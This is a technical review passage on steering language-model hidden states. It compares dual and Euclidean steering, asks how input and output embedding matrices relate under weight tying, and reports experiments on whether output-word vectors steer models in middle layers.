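Neither paper by Park and colleagues derives the older method from the newer one, but the derivation is short. If λ = 0, every word's score is zero, so the softmax gives all words the same probability. The prediction-weighted covariance then weights the vocabulary uniformly:

Cov[γ | λ = 0] = Cov(γ).

Without regularization, the first step of dual steering solves Cov(γ)v = β, which gives v = Cov(γ)⁻¹β. If the probe β is the unembedding representation γ̄_W, this is the causal inner product's formula for the embedding representation. The fixed inner product is thus the special case in which the model assigns equal probability to every possible next token.

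The matrix identity behind this link has precedents. Statisticians call Cov[γ | λ] the Fisher information matrix, and *Natural Alpha Embeddings* (2019) notes that, for centered word vectors, the uniform covariance is proportional to the Fisher information at a uniform distribution. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, makes the connection to the causal inner product explicit. When all scores are divided by a temperature, the prediction approaches a uniform distribution as the temperature grows without limit.

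One matrix can sometimes serve every context. In the four-word toy model, gender and language stay independent for any λ, so Cov[γ | λ]⁻¹ always turns the gender probe (1, 0) into a multiple of (1, −1). Adding the code token at (1, −2), which pulled the uniform estimate to a multiple of (6, −1), makes the result depend on the context. For the context vector (0, 3), the French words have a total probability of 95% and the code token has 0.006%. The prediction-weighted covariance then gives a multiple of (1, −0.99), which is close to the right direction, without anyone having to identify the token as junk.

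Xu's experiments show that uniform weights can also be misleading in real models. He measured a change to the final hidden state in two ways. The first sums the squared changes in log-odds over all token pairs with equal weight, which gives the squared length under the causal inner product up to a constant factor. The second is the KL divergence, which for small changes weights each pair by the product of the two tokens' probabilities. If "cup" and "glass" are both likely next words, a small change in their relative scores matters greatly for the prediction. The same change between two implausible words hardly matters, but the uniform measure counts both changes equally.

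In ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families, Xu took the 5% of directions along which the vocabulary varies least and replaced the hidden state's component along them with its average over other texts. These changes moved the scores less than random changes of the same length did, but on average they changed the prediction several times as much. The leading candidates for the next word often differed along these directions, even though the vocabulary as a whole varied little along them.

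This is a problem for the causal inner product, which magnifies a steering vector most along these directions. Under that inner product, movement along them counts as nearly harmless. Xu's results suggest that it often isn't, although he didn't test concept steering, and the total change in prediction was larger than for random changes in only 47 to 68% of documents, depending on the model.

A fixed matrix could also use better weights. Picozzi averaged a prediction-weighted matrix over a set of reference prompts and used the average to compute reusable changes. These changes carried over to new prompts and disturbed the model's behavior on the reference prompts less than changes based on ordinary distance did. The average no longer fits each context exactly, but it still gives more weight to words the model might plausibly write.

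### Tests on text and images

Park and colleagues tested dual steering on Gemma-3-4B, a language model from Google, and MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches text with images. The Gemma concepts were English⇒French and three changes of verb form, such as "maintain" to "maintains". For MetaCLIP-2, the context vector came from a caption, and the softmax was over images instead of words. The MetaCLIP-2 concepts included yellow⇒green for synthetic pictures of colored shapes and carrot⇒broccoli for photographs.

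For each concept, they computed two probes. One was the difference between the average context vectors for texts with and without the concept, and the other was the same difference in dual coordinates. They then compared Euclidean and dual steering with both probes at equal probabilities of the target concept, using three measures of off-target change:

- the total probability of the counterfactual pairs, which should stay constant;
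- the KL divergence between the predictions before and after steering, with each pair merged into a single item;
- the change in the ranking of these items, measured by the difference in 1/rank, so that falling from first to second place counts far more than falling from tenth to eleventh.

Both methods brought the target concept's probability close to 1, but dual steering generally did better on all three off-target measures. One Gemma prompt ended "what it costs US taxpayers to build and". Dual steering moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates", whereas Euclidean steering put much of it on the word "to" along the way. For the caption "a photo of one cat" and the concept cat⇒dog, Euclidean steering temporarily made a picture of a cat and a dog the most likely image, while dual steering moved probability directly to pictures of dogs.

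Euclidean steering also sometimes kept the KL divergence low. This happened when the total probability of the pairs stayed roughly constant, often when the steering direction was the difference between average context vectors. That difference is a displacement between contexts, so adding it to a context vector involves no type mismatch. Even then, the ranking of unrelated words could shift considerably, and Park and colleagues still recommend dual steering.

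The low KL divergence is the least surprising result, because the algorithm is designed to minimize almost the same quantity. The other two measures provide more independent evidence. The Gemma test used only contexts where the three most likely tokens all belonged to the relevant word group and had a combined probability of at least 70%. This selection probably doesn't favor dual steering, since plain addition can do well when the pairs have nearly all the probability. But it excludes contexts where the model splits probability fairly evenly between verbs and other words.

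The probes also didn't satisfy the theorem's assumption that context vectors with the same probe reading give the target concept the same probability. At the same reading, steered context vectors typically gave the concept a lower probability than real contexts did. Even so, dual steering preserved unrelated predictions better.

Park and colleagues compared dual steering with adding β. They didn't compare it with adding Cov(γ)⁻¹β, which is the most relevant comparison for the causal inner product. Their results are good evidence that correcting the direction helps, but they don't show how much of the benefit comes from recomputing the matrix for each context.

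All of these tests directly changed the vector that enters the softmax. Wang and colleagues used the same prediction-weighted matrix to steer verb forms from earlier layers. It reached only 22 to 37% of the target probabilities in Llama-3-8B and 13 to 20% in Qwen3-8B. A version that accounted for the intervening layers reached 98 to 100%.

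## What changes when input and output share one embedding matrix?

Many language models use a single matrix both to look up input words and to score possible output words. With this arrangement, called weight tying, W_E and W_U are the same matrix, so "king" has one stored vector instead of two. Tying changes the word vectors considerably, but a concept still has separate embedding and unembedding directions.

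### From two vectors per word to one

Word2vec, the 2013 program that made word vectors popular, learned an input vector and an output vector for each word. Its skip-gram version multiplied a word's input vector by the output vectors of other words to predict which of them appeared nearby. Users normally kept only the input vectors.

Using one vector for a word's input and output works badly in word2vec because a word seldom appears next to itself. The score of "king" as a neighbor of "king" would be the vector's inner product with itself, which is its squared length and can't be negative. Training therefore has to shrink the vector to make the pair improbable. *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (Press and Wolf, 2016) credits this argument to Yoav Goldberg and Omer Levy and reports a test that supports it. On MEN, a benchmark of human similarity judgments, the correlation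 was 0.66 for separate input vectors, 0.61 for separate output vectors and 0.50 for shared ones.

The layers between a language model's input and output embedding matrices can turn the vector of the word just read into one that gives other words high scores. When Press and Wolf used one matrix for both input and output in LSTMs, the recurrent networks then in common use, predictions improved. For a large LSTM on a small corpus of news text, test perplexity (the exponential of the average loss, where lower is better) fell from 78.4 to 74.3, while the number of parameters fell from 66 million to 51 million. Perplexity on the training text rose from 37.8 to 48.5, so the smaller model fit its training data less closely but generalized better.

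Inan, Khosravi and Socher (2016), in *Tying Word Vectors and Word Classifiers*, reached the same proposal from theory. Ordinary training gives no credit for predicting a near-synonym of the correct word. They added a loss term that does give such credit, based on the similarity of the input vectors. They then considered an idealized case in which only this term counts, training fits it perfectly, and a high temperature makes the probabilities nearly uniform. In that case

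W_U = W_E A

for some square matrix A. The scores are W_U λ = W_E(Aλ), so a model that reuses W_E loses nothing as long as its layers can produce Aλ instead of λ.

This result depends on the added term. In a small experiment, Inan and colleagues measured how far the two tables were from satisfying such an equation, on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance was about 0.06 when they trained only on the added term, but almost 1 with the ordinary loss, which is roughly what two unrelated tables would give. Tying helped even without the added term, lowering test perplexity from 72.6 to 69.0 in their largest LSTM.

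### Which models tie their tables

GPT-2 and BERT adopted tying, and it is still common in small models. *Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) lists Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and SmolLM2 among the open models that tie, and DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and OLMo 2 among those that don't. Pythia and Llama 3 also have separate input and output matrices. Qwen3 ties them in its 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B versions but not in versions from 8B upward.

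Tying the embedding and unembedding matrices matters most for small models, where they hold a large share of the parameters. According to Lopardo and colleagues, the two matrices hold 73% of the parameters in Pythia-70M, so sharing one would shrink the model by more than a third. In Pythia-2.8B they hold 9%, so sharing one would shrink the model by less than 5%.

There is less evidence on whether separate tables make a model better. Lopardo and colleagues cite work by Hyung Won Chung and colleagues on multilingual models, in which separate tables raised the average benchmark score from 62.3 to 62.7. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, trained much smaller models with shared and with separate tables. Separate tables gave a lower loss with 4 million parameters outside the tables (6.68 against 6.78), but a slightly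 higher one with 75 million (4.62 against 4.59). The practice of untying larger models would lead one to expect the opposite, but the differences are small and these models are tiny by current standards.

### Two jobs for one row

An input row has to identify the word the model has just read, whereas an output row has to score its word higher than the alternatives where that word belongs and lower elsewhere. These functions require different vectors. For example, much the same text can follow "King" and "king", so their input rows can be nearly identical, but their output rows must differ enough for the model to use the context to choose between them as the next word.

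In practice, one table can partly satisfy both demands. Shravan looked up the nearest neighbors of words such as "run" in the input tables of six models. Most were the same word with a capital letter or a leading space, not related words such as "running". This was true of both tied and untied models, so also using a table for output doesn't prevent spelling variants from staying close together.

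The rows of the output matrix also reflect how common a word is. *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* (2024) found that a token's output probability correlates strongly with only a few directions in that matrix, nearly all of them among those along which the rows vary most. This may be why the frequent⇒infrequent direction in LLaMA-2 overlapped with so many unrelated concepts under the ordinary dot product.

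Training also updates the two kinds of row differently. If the correct next word is y*, a step of gradient descent changes each unembedding vector by

Δγ(y) = η (1[y = y*] − P(y | x)) λ(x),

where η is the step size and 1[y = y*] is 1 for the correct word and 0 for all others. Suppose a model gives "king" 60% and "queen" 30% after "Long live the", and the text continues with "queen". The vector for "queen" moves by 0.7ηλ(x), the vector for "king" moves by −0.6ηλ(x), and every other vector moves slightly away from λ(x). An input row, by contrast, changes only when its token appears in the text being read.

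Press and Wolf concluded that a shared table should develop more like an output table than an input table. To check this, they ranked all pairs of words by similarity in each table and correlated the rankings. In the large LSTM, the shared table's ranking had a correlation of 0.77 with the separate output table's ranking and 0.45 with the separate input table's.

### Comparing shared and separate tables

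Lopardo and colleagues asked the same question about transformers by comparing tied and untied models that were otherwise similar. The closest match was between two versions of OLMo-1B, one released in February 2024 with a shared table and the other in July with separate tables. They also compared GPT-Neo-2.7B (tied) with Pythia-2.8B (untied).

Separately trained models use different coordinates, so each pair of matrices has to be aligned before their vectors can be compared. The table shows the average cosine between the two vectors for the same token with no alignment, after the best rotation (allowing reflections), and after the best linear map, which can also stretch and shear. Each alignment used a single map for the whole vocabulary.

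| Tables compared | No alignment | Best rotation | Best linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo: separate input and separate output | 0.012 | 0.440 | 0.574 |
| OLMo: separate output and shared | 0.014 | 0.669 | 0.719 |
| OLMo: separate input and shared | 0.001 | 0.420 | 0.525 |
| Pythia: separate input and separate output | −0.001 | 0.456 | 0.518 |
| Pythia output and GPT-Neo shared | 0.001 | 0.507 | 0.637 |
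| Pythia input and GPT-Neo shared | 0.000 | 0.376 | 0.507 |

Even unrelated matrices would score above zero after alignment, because a map with millions of parameters can fit some noise. For random matrices of OLMo-1B's size, the expected cosine is about 0.17 after the best rotation and 0.20 after the best linear map. The aligned values in the table are all well above these baselines. In both families, the shared matrix is closest to the separate output matrix.

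Vectors in Qwen3-4B (tied) and Qwen3-8B (untied) have different numbers of coordinates, so Lopardo and colleagues compared each token's ten nearest neighbors instead. Qwen3-4B's shared table had 71% of its neighbors in common with Qwen3-8B's output table and 37% with its input table. GPT-Neo's shared table had only 41% in common with Pythia's output table and 37% with its input table, while Pythia's own two tables had 61% in common. The difference between GPT-Neo and Pythia therefore seems to matter more than the difference between input and output, so this pair is weaker evidence than the other two. Each comparison also rests on a single training run of each model.

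### Gradients and early layers

Lopardo and colleagues attribute the resemblance to stronger training signals from the output side. After 20,000 steps of training the untied OLMo-1B, the output vectors had turned further from their random starting values than the input vectors had, with average cosine similarities to those values of 0.56 and 0.87, respectively. They then trained a tied OLMo-1B from scratch and recorded the gradients that reached the shared matrix from its use at the input and at the output. Gradients from the output accounted for about 70% of the total gradient norm during the first 1,000 steps.

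To test whether this imbalance was the cause, they multiplied the input-side gradients by five. After 10,000 steps, the shared table's cosine with the separate input table had risen from 0.216 to 0.222, and its cosine with the separate output table had fallen from 0.384 to 0.369. Both changes were in the predicted direction but small. If the split was still roughly 70 to 30 before scaling, the multiplication would have raised the input side's share to about 68%. Yet the shared table remained much closer to the output table, so gradient size seems to explain only a small part of the resemblance.

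Another likely reason is that the separate input table had learned little by that point. Lopardo and colleagues report that its vectors still had nearly their initial lengths after 10,000 steps, and a cosine of 0.216 is only slightly above the chance level for a rotation. A shared table can't closely resemble an input table that is still mostly random. This explanation applies less to the fully trained models, whose input tables were trained for much longer.

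Lopardo and colleagues also tested whether sharing the matrix harms the early layers, using a method called the tuned lens. For each layer, it trains a linear map and a constant to predict the model's final output from that layer's hidden state. At the input to the first layer, the remaining error, measured as KL divergence, was 9.2 bits for the tied OLMo-1B and 7.0 for the untied one. It was 17 bits for the tied GPT-Neo and 7 for the untied Pythia, and 25 for the tied Qwen3 model and 12 for the untied one. In the last two pairs, the errors started to converge around the tenth layer. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that a matrix suited to output gives the early layers a worse starting point, but they acknowledge that later layers may compensate.

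The two larger gaps are hard to interpret. Under the usual definition of the tuned lens, a lens that gave every token the same probability would have an error of at most about 16 bits for GPT-Neo and 17 for Qwen3. The lenses for the tied models did worse than that, which suggests that these lenses were not trained successfully. The OLMo comparison doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence that sharing the matrix has a drawback, though it comes from one pair of models.

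### How near-zero cosines fit with related tables

In the untied OLMo-1B, a token's input and output vectors are nearly perpendicular, but a linear map brings them to an average cosine of 0.574. Unlike the raw cosine, which compares the directions of a token's two vectors, the aligned cosine depends on whether all the tokens are arranged similarly in the two matrices.

Suppose three tokens have input vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and a quarter turn gives their output vectors, (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (−1, 1). Each token's two vectors have a cosine of 0, but turning the output vectors back makes every cosine 1. The quarter turn corresponds to the matrix A in Inan and colleagues' notation. The input and output tables in real models are related much less closely. A cosine of 0.574 means the best map accounts for only about a third of a typical vector's squared length.

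Within one model, the near-zero raw cosine matters because part of the input vector for "king" can persist in the residual stream until the last step. There it contributes to the score of "king" as the next word, in proportion to the inner product of that word's input and output vectors. The contribution is small if the two vectors are nearly perpendicular. In a tied model, the inner product is the vector's squared length, so the layers must offset it or the model will tend to repeat the word it has just read. Word2vec has the same difficulty with shared vectors but has no layers to correct it.

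### How tying changes the spread of word vectors

Tying also affects how similar the vectors of different words are. Guha computed the cosine between every pair of input vectors in each model and took the mean plus two standard deviations as a threshold for unusually similar pairs. The threshold was 0.208 for the tied Qwen3-4B but 0.060 for the untied Qwen3-8B. Most models with a threshold above 0.2 were tied, but the untied GPT-OSS-20B had a threshold of 0.281, and the tied Gemma 3 27B had one of 0.074.

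Tying has the opposite effect on the output side. In the models with 75 million parameters outside the tables, Kulkarni and colleagues found an average cosine between unembedding vectors of 0.66 with separate tables and 0.56 with a shared one. The effective rank, which measures how evenly a table's variation is distributed over the available dimensions, rose with tying from 84.6% to 87.6% in these models and from 48.7% to 56.2% in the smallest models, with 4 million parameters.

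The two findings are compatible. When the matrices are separate, input vectors are usually close to perpendicular to one another, while output vectors tend to point in similar directions. A shared matrix has to serve both purposes, and its vectors end up in between. We can infer little about concept directions from either finding, because a high average cosine can come from a component that all the vectors share, and subtracting "king" from "queen" removes any such component.

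### One matrix, still two gender directions

Tying makes W_E equal to W_U, but it doesn't make a concept's embedding and unembedding representations equal, because the layers still compute the context vectors. In the toy model, using the four word vectors as the input table too leaves the directions that measure and change gender at (1, 0) and (1, −1), because their derivation doesn't use W_E. A tied model therefore still needs the covariance correction.

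Tying restricts the choice of coordinates, at least if we ignore normalization. Suppose we multiply every hidden state by an invertible matrix B and adjust the layers to match. Each input vector e becomes Be, and each unembedding vector γ becomes B^(−T)γ. If the table is shared both before and after the change, B must equal B^(−T), which is true only of rotations and reflections. Angles between word vectors are therefore less arbitrary in a tied model. But tying doesn't make separable concepts perpendicular, and in the toy model, gender and language would still be 45 degrees apart.

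Gu, Aleti and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Weight Tying*, make a similar distinction for individual words. To represent an output word as a hidden state, they use the pseudoinverse of the output matrix, which gives the vector

(W_UᵀW_U)⁻¹ γ(y).

If the unembedding vectors average to zero, W_UᵀW_U is the number of tokens times Cov(γ). Apart from that constant, the formula is then the same as the causal inner product's conversion, applied to a word instead of a concept. In an ordinary tied model, the input vector is γ(y) itself, so it generally differs from the converted output vector. The two agree for every word only if W_UᵀW_U is the identity matrix.

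Gu and colleagues propose a form of tying in which converting a word's output vector gives its input vector. The model stores one vector z per word, in a table Z with ZᵀZ = I, and one symmetric, invertible matrix T. It reads a word as T⁻¹z and scores it with Tz. Then W_UᵀW_U = T², and conversion multiplies the output vector by the inverse of this matrix, which gives T⁻²Tz = T⁻¹z, the input vector. In tests on models with 256 million to 1.3 billion parameters, this method improved further training of existing models but could hurt models trained from scratch. It makes a word's two stored vectors agree, but it doesn't determine how the layers represent gender in a context vector.

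The available tests of concepts in tied models also favor a correction. The causal inner product gave a much clearer pattern than the ordinary one in Gemma-2B, and dual steering generally did better than adding the probe in Gemma-3-4B, which is also tied. Park and colleagues suspected that tying explains the Gemma-2B result, but that model also differs from LLaMA-2 7B in size, vocabulary and training data. Comparing the same heatmaps for the tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B would test their suggestion better.

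All of these comparisons between W_E and W_U use token vectors. Guha tested the arithmetic of "king", "man" and "woman" in the input table only, and Lopardo and colleagues didn't compare concept directions. No published study appears to estimate a gender direction separately in each table of an untied model and measure how well the two directions agree after alignment.

We can't predict from the token results what such a study would find, because averaging over word pairs can reveal agreement that individual words obscure. Suppose that, after alignment, each "female minus male" difference consists of a gender part of length 1, the same for every pair in both tables, and an unrelated part of length 2 that varies independently between pairs and tables. For a single pair, the expected cosine between the tables is about 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. Averaging over 11 pairs, the number Park and colleagues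 had for gender, reduces the squared length of the unrelated part from 4 to about 0.36 and raises the cosine to about 0.73. If the input table had no consistent gender direction, averaging would not help. Researchers would have to fit the alignment on words outside the 11 pairs, so that the fitting doesn't itself create the agreement they measure.

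## Do output-word vectors steer a model when added in the middle layers?

In Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, output-word vectors steer well in about the last quarter of the layers. In somewhat earlier layers, they do much worse than mean-difference vectors of the same length, and in roughly the first 40% of the layers neither kind has much effect. The experiments had the model choose a tool by name, which favors output-word vectors because the choice appears as a single next word.

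### Two routes to the output

Suppose we add a vector v to the hidden state hˡ that goes into layer ℓ. Each layer adds its own output to the hidden state, so the last hidden state is

hˡ + v + (the outputs of layer ℓ and all later layers).

One copy of v therefore reaches the end unchanged. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* uses this to explain why adding γ(y) in an earlier layer may still make the word y more likely. The logit lens, which applies the output matrix directly to earlier hidden states, relies on similar reasoning.

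Adding v can also affect the model's output indirectly. The later layers receive a hidden state that now contains v, so their own outputs may change. These changes can strengthen the direct effect of v, cancel it or turn it into a different effect.

The direct route can be weak because hidden states grow with depth. For example, adding a vector v of length 10 to a middle-layer hidden state of length 50 is a large change. But if no later layer responds to v and the last hidden state has length 500, v is only 2% as long as that state when the final normalization rescales it.

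The indirect route may fail because the later layers respond to other directions. A layer that helps choose between "king" and "queen" has its own weights, which need not respond to γ("queen") − γ("king"). The output matrix does respond to that direction, but it is applied only after the last layer.

Normalization inside the layers can also weaken an added vector's effect. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors, one layer at a time, to improve a model's answers to math problems. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, vectors at layers 23 and 24 gave an average accuracy of about 21%, compared with 36% at layer 22 and 38% at layer 25. The normalization at the start of layer 25 accounted for most of this loss, since inserting the vector just after it largely closed the gap.

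### What a fair comparison needs

A longer vector usually has more effect, so a comparison between two kinds of vector should use the same length for both. It should also include a random vector of that length, since any large disturbance can change what a model writes. It should cover several layers, because the balance between the two routes changes with depth.

Checking whether the target word becomes more likely isn't enough. If we ignore normalization, adding γ("queen") at the last layer raises the score of "queen" by the squared length of γ("queen"), whether or not the model has a general direction for gender. A better test would also measure the odds of other female words, or look at what the model writes after the first word.

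Vectors of equal length can also differ in their direct effect on the output. The final normalization multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, so the hidden-state direction that most directly raises a word's score is γ(y) with each coordinate multiplied by its factor. A vector along this direction, called the word's output direction, has ten times the direct effect of an equally long vector whose cosine with it is 0.1. If the second vector steers better, its advantage must come from its effect on later layers.

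### "Anger" minus "Calm" in GPT-2-XL

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this kind, for a different reason, in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*. They had steered GPT-2-XL by taking its layer-20 hidden states for "Anger", subtracting those for "Calm", multiplying the difference by 10 and adding the result at layer 20 while the model continued a prompt. They wanted to know whether the effect came from the computation in the first 20 layers or just from the two words' input embeddings.

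Turner and colleagues therefore added the difference between the input embeddings at layer 20 instead of the original vector. For the prompt "I think you're", the original vector produced a stream of obscene insults, while the embedding difference produced a mild complaint that the reader was "a little bit of a liar". They concluded that the embeddings had at most a very small effect on anger, and that the first 20 layers produced most of the effect.

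GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its input and output embeddings, so the same experiment also tested the difference between two unembedding vectors. It is a weak test of output vectors, though, because Turner and colleagues printed one sample for each condition and didn't report matching the lengths of the differences they added. They noted that hidden states were much shorter in the earliest layers than at layer 20, with a large jump between layers 0 and 2, so multiplying both differences by 10 may have left the embedding difference too short to matter. When they took the hidden states from just before layer 2 and added their difference at layer 20, the completions became noticeably angrier, though some were still friendly. That difference was both longer and more processed, so the result doesn't show which property mattered.

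Another experiment in the same paper suggests that where the vector is added also matters. Turner and colleagues subtracted the vector for a space from the vector for "weddings", and adding the result made GPT-2-XL write about weddings even at the first layer. The effect peaked at layer 6, where over 90% of completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without steering. Before any layer has run, such a vector is the difference between two rows of the shared matrix. An output vector can therefore steer a tied model from the bottom. This mechanism differs from the direct route to the output, presumably because the early layers normally receive input embeddings and process the vector much like an extra word.

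### Choosing a tool

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a much more careful comparison in *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*. A tool is a function, such as a weather lookup or a translator, that a model calls by writing its name and arguments. The prompt lists 15 tools, gives a request such as "What is the weather in Tokyo?" and begins the answer, so the model's next words are the name of a tool.

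For each tool, Wu and colleagues averaged the hidden states at the last prompt token over two example requests. They subtracted one tool's average from another's to get a mean-difference direction, then added 0.7 times this difference only at the last prompt token. They tested all 210 ordered pairs of tools on a third request left out of the averages. They counted a switch only if the model wrote the target tool's full name.

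At the last layer, this switched 56 to 78% of the pairs in eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. Without steering, the models named the target in at most 1% of the pairs. Many of the failures occurred because four tools had names starting with "get", and an edit at the last layer can change only the first token the model writes. Steering a weather request toward the news tool makes the model write "get", as it would have anyway, and then continue with the weather tool's name. To avoid this, Wu and colleagues also used a renamed list in which every tool has a different first token.

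They then compared five directions at eight depths in three models, always at the same length:

- the mean difference between the two tools;
- the mean difference without its component along the difference between the two tools' output directions;
- the difference between the two tools' output directions;
- the target tool's output direction alone;
- a random direction.

Each tool's output direction is that of the first token in its name. The table shows the number of switches out of 210 on the renamed list at selected layers. Depth is given as a percentage of the layers.

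| Model and layer | Depth | Mean difference | Output part removed | Output difference | Target's output direction | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, 16 | 48% | 6 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 4B, 20 | 61% | 108 | 101 | 37 | 13 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 4B, 23 | 70% | 170 | 101 | 203 | 171 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 4B, 26 | 79% | 184 | 46 | 210 | 207 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 4B, 33 | 100% | 187 | 1 | 210 | 210 | 1 |
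| Qwen3-4B, 21 | 60% | 9 | 9 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen3-4B, 24 | 69% | 123 | 103 | 69 | 47 | 2 |
| Qwen3-4B, 28 | 80% | 183 | 147 | 175 | 133 | 2 |
| Qwen3-4B, 35 | 100% | 188 | 2 | 210 | 210 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 12 | 39% | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 16 | 52% | 63 | 60 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 19 | 61% | 121 | 110 | 72 | 57 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 22 | 71% | 160 | 130 | 197 | 150 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 31 | 100% | 165 | 1 | 210 | 210 | 1 |

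In the earliest layers, no direction steers the model. We can't conclude much about output vectors in particular from this, because the choice of tool doesn't seem to have reached the last prompt token yet. In a related experiment at layer 13 of Gemma 3 4B, Wu and colleagues took the difference between the last token's hidden states for two requests and added all of it to that token, and the scores of the two tools hardly changed.

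The most informative rows are layer 20 in Gemma, layer 24 in Qwen, and layers 16 and 19 in Llama, where the mean difference clearly beats the output directions. At layer 20 of Gemma, the mean difference has an average cosine of only 0.05 with the output difference, so a step of the same length along the output difference has about 20 times as large a direct effect on the tools' relative scores. Yet that step switches only 37 pairs, while the mean difference switches 108. The direct effect is about 10 times as large at layer 24 of Qwen and about 50 times as large at layer 16 of Llama.

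A few layers later, the order reverses. At layer 23 of Gemma, with ten layers still to run, the output difference switches 203 pairs and the mean difference 170. Wu and colleagues emphasize the earlier layers, where the mean difference switches more pairs, but the later results matter just as much for steering with output vectors, because they show that these vectors can work before the last layer.

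Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3-4B tie their embedding and unembedding matrices, while Llama 3.1 8B has separate ones. The same reversal occurs in all three, so tying is not necessary for it. We can't tell from these models whether tying changes the point at which the reversal happens, because they differ in many other ways.

### How robust the comparison is

Wu and colleagues define each model's peak layer as the tested layer with the largest gap in favor of the mean difference, which is layer 20 for Gemma, 24 for Qwen and 16 for Llama. They chose these layers on the same requests they used for testing, so the gap could be partly luck. To check, they kept the layers fixed and repeated the test with each of the other two requests left out. On the original tool list, the mean difference switched 83 and 87 pairs in Gemma, while the target's output direction switched 0 and 5. The mean difference also switched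 more pairs both times in Qwen (89 and 108 against 9 and 33) and Llama (36 and 56 against 0 and 4).

A separate run used 100 pairs and steps as long as the full distance between the two tool averages. At layer 23 of Qwen, the mean difference switched 46% of the pairs and the output directions switched none. The mean difference switched 59% at layer 28 and 66% at layer 32, compared with 36% and 78% for the output difference. The ordering therefore doesn't depend on the factor of 0.7.

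A much longer output vector might still succeed at the earlier layers. Wu and colleagues set the length by the distance between tool averages at each layer, which is natural for the mean difference but arbitrary for an output direction. If hidden states grow a lot in later layers, a vector of that length has little direct effect on the output. The comparison therefore shows only that the mean difference has more effect per unit of length.

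The measure favors output vectors, because getting the model to name a tool is very close to raising the score of the name's first token. The arguments that the model writes after the name don't show that steering changed anything else. Steering Gemma from the weather tool to the search tool, for example, did change the argument from "Tokyo" to "weather in Tokyo". But when Wu and colleagues wrote the target tool's name into the prompt without steering, the arguments fit the new tool about as often. In Gemma the rate was 70% with either method, and in Qwen it was 27% without steering and 23% with it.

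### Removing the direct route

If the mean difference works partly through later layers, it should still work without its direct effect on the output. Wu and colleagues tested this on the original tool list by removing the mean difference's components along the output directions of all 15 tools and rescaling what was left to the original length.

| Model | Peak layer: full direction | Peak layer: output parts removed | Last layer: full direction | Last layer: output parts removed |
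|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 91 | 91 | 120 | 1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 122 | 112 | 148 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54 | 52 | 126 | 0 |

At the peak layers, 92 to 100% of the switches remained. At the last layer, at most 2 of 210 pairs switched.

The last-layer result follows almost entirely from arithmetic. Adding a vector perpendicular to all 15 output directions doesn't change the inner products with them. The final normalization then divides all 15 scores by the same number, so the highest-scoring tool stays the same. The remaining 0 to 2 switches roughly match the number of pairs in which the unsteered model already named the target.

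The peak-layer result is the real evidence because it could have come out differently. At that layer, the altered vector has no direct effect on the tools' scores, so later layers must have produced practically all the switches by responding to it. Those layers must eventually raise the score of the target's name, since nothing else can change the next word. But the direction they respond to in the middle of the network is almost perpendicular to the one the output matrix uses to compute that score.

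This changes gradually with depth. On the renamed list, removing the output difference between the two tools from the mean difference eliminates 7 of 108 switches at layer 20 of Gemma, 69 of 170 at layer 23 and 138 of 184 at layer 26.

A similar mismatch appears when reading a hidden state. Using the base version of Qwen3-4B, Wu and colleagues tried to identify which of about four functions a request needed. At layer 28, comparing the hidden state with average hidden states for each function gave the right answer 61% of the time. Applying the final normalization and the output matrix gave 28%, about chance. At the last layer, both methods were right 62% of the time. The information was present at layer 28, but not in a form the output matrix could use. However, the comparison put the output matrix at a disadvantage, because the normalization before it is calibrated for the last layer.

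Steering with an artificial vector might work through directions that the model doesn't normally use. To check, Wu and colleagues took the model's own hidden states for two requests that need different tools and added the difference between them to one of the runs. They then added only the part of this difference along the mean-difference direction, which they had built from other requests. Across 29 layers of five models where the full difference had a sizable effect, this part produced 30 to 84% of that effect, and the remainder produced 17 to 49%. The mean difference captures a good share, but not all, of what distinguishes the two requests inside the model.

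### Cosines with the two matrices

Researchers often compare a steering vector with the rows of W_E or W_U to find out what it represents. The comparison needs no further runs of the model, but it shows only that the vectors are similar.

In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning habits such as backtracking, where a model abandons one approach and tries another. They used small models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its R1 reasoning model. For each habit and layer, they computed a mean-difference vector and found its highest cosine similarity with any row of the input matrix and, separately, with any row of the output matrix.

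In the version based on Llama 8B, vectors from the first layers closely resembled rows of the input matrix, but in the version based on Qwen 14B they didn't. The resemblance in Llama is probably because the habits have characteristic words. Backtracking often begins with "Wait", and the hidden state in an early layer still consists largely of the current word's input embedding, so averaging over such passages retains that word's embedding.

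Venhoff and colleagues avoided those early layers because of the resemblance, and steered the Llama version at layer 12. Their vectors increased or reduced the habits. But they steered only at the layers they had selected, so they didn't test whether vectors that resemble input embeddings steer worse.

A highest cosine also needs a suitable baseline, because it is the largest value from a very large number of comparisons. A random vector in 4,096 dimensions would have a highest cosine of about 0.07 with a vocabulary of 128,000 unrelated rows, several times the chance level for a single row. Even with a cosine of 0.3, which is a clear resemblance, 91% of the vector's squared length lies in other directions, and any of those could be responsible for the steering.

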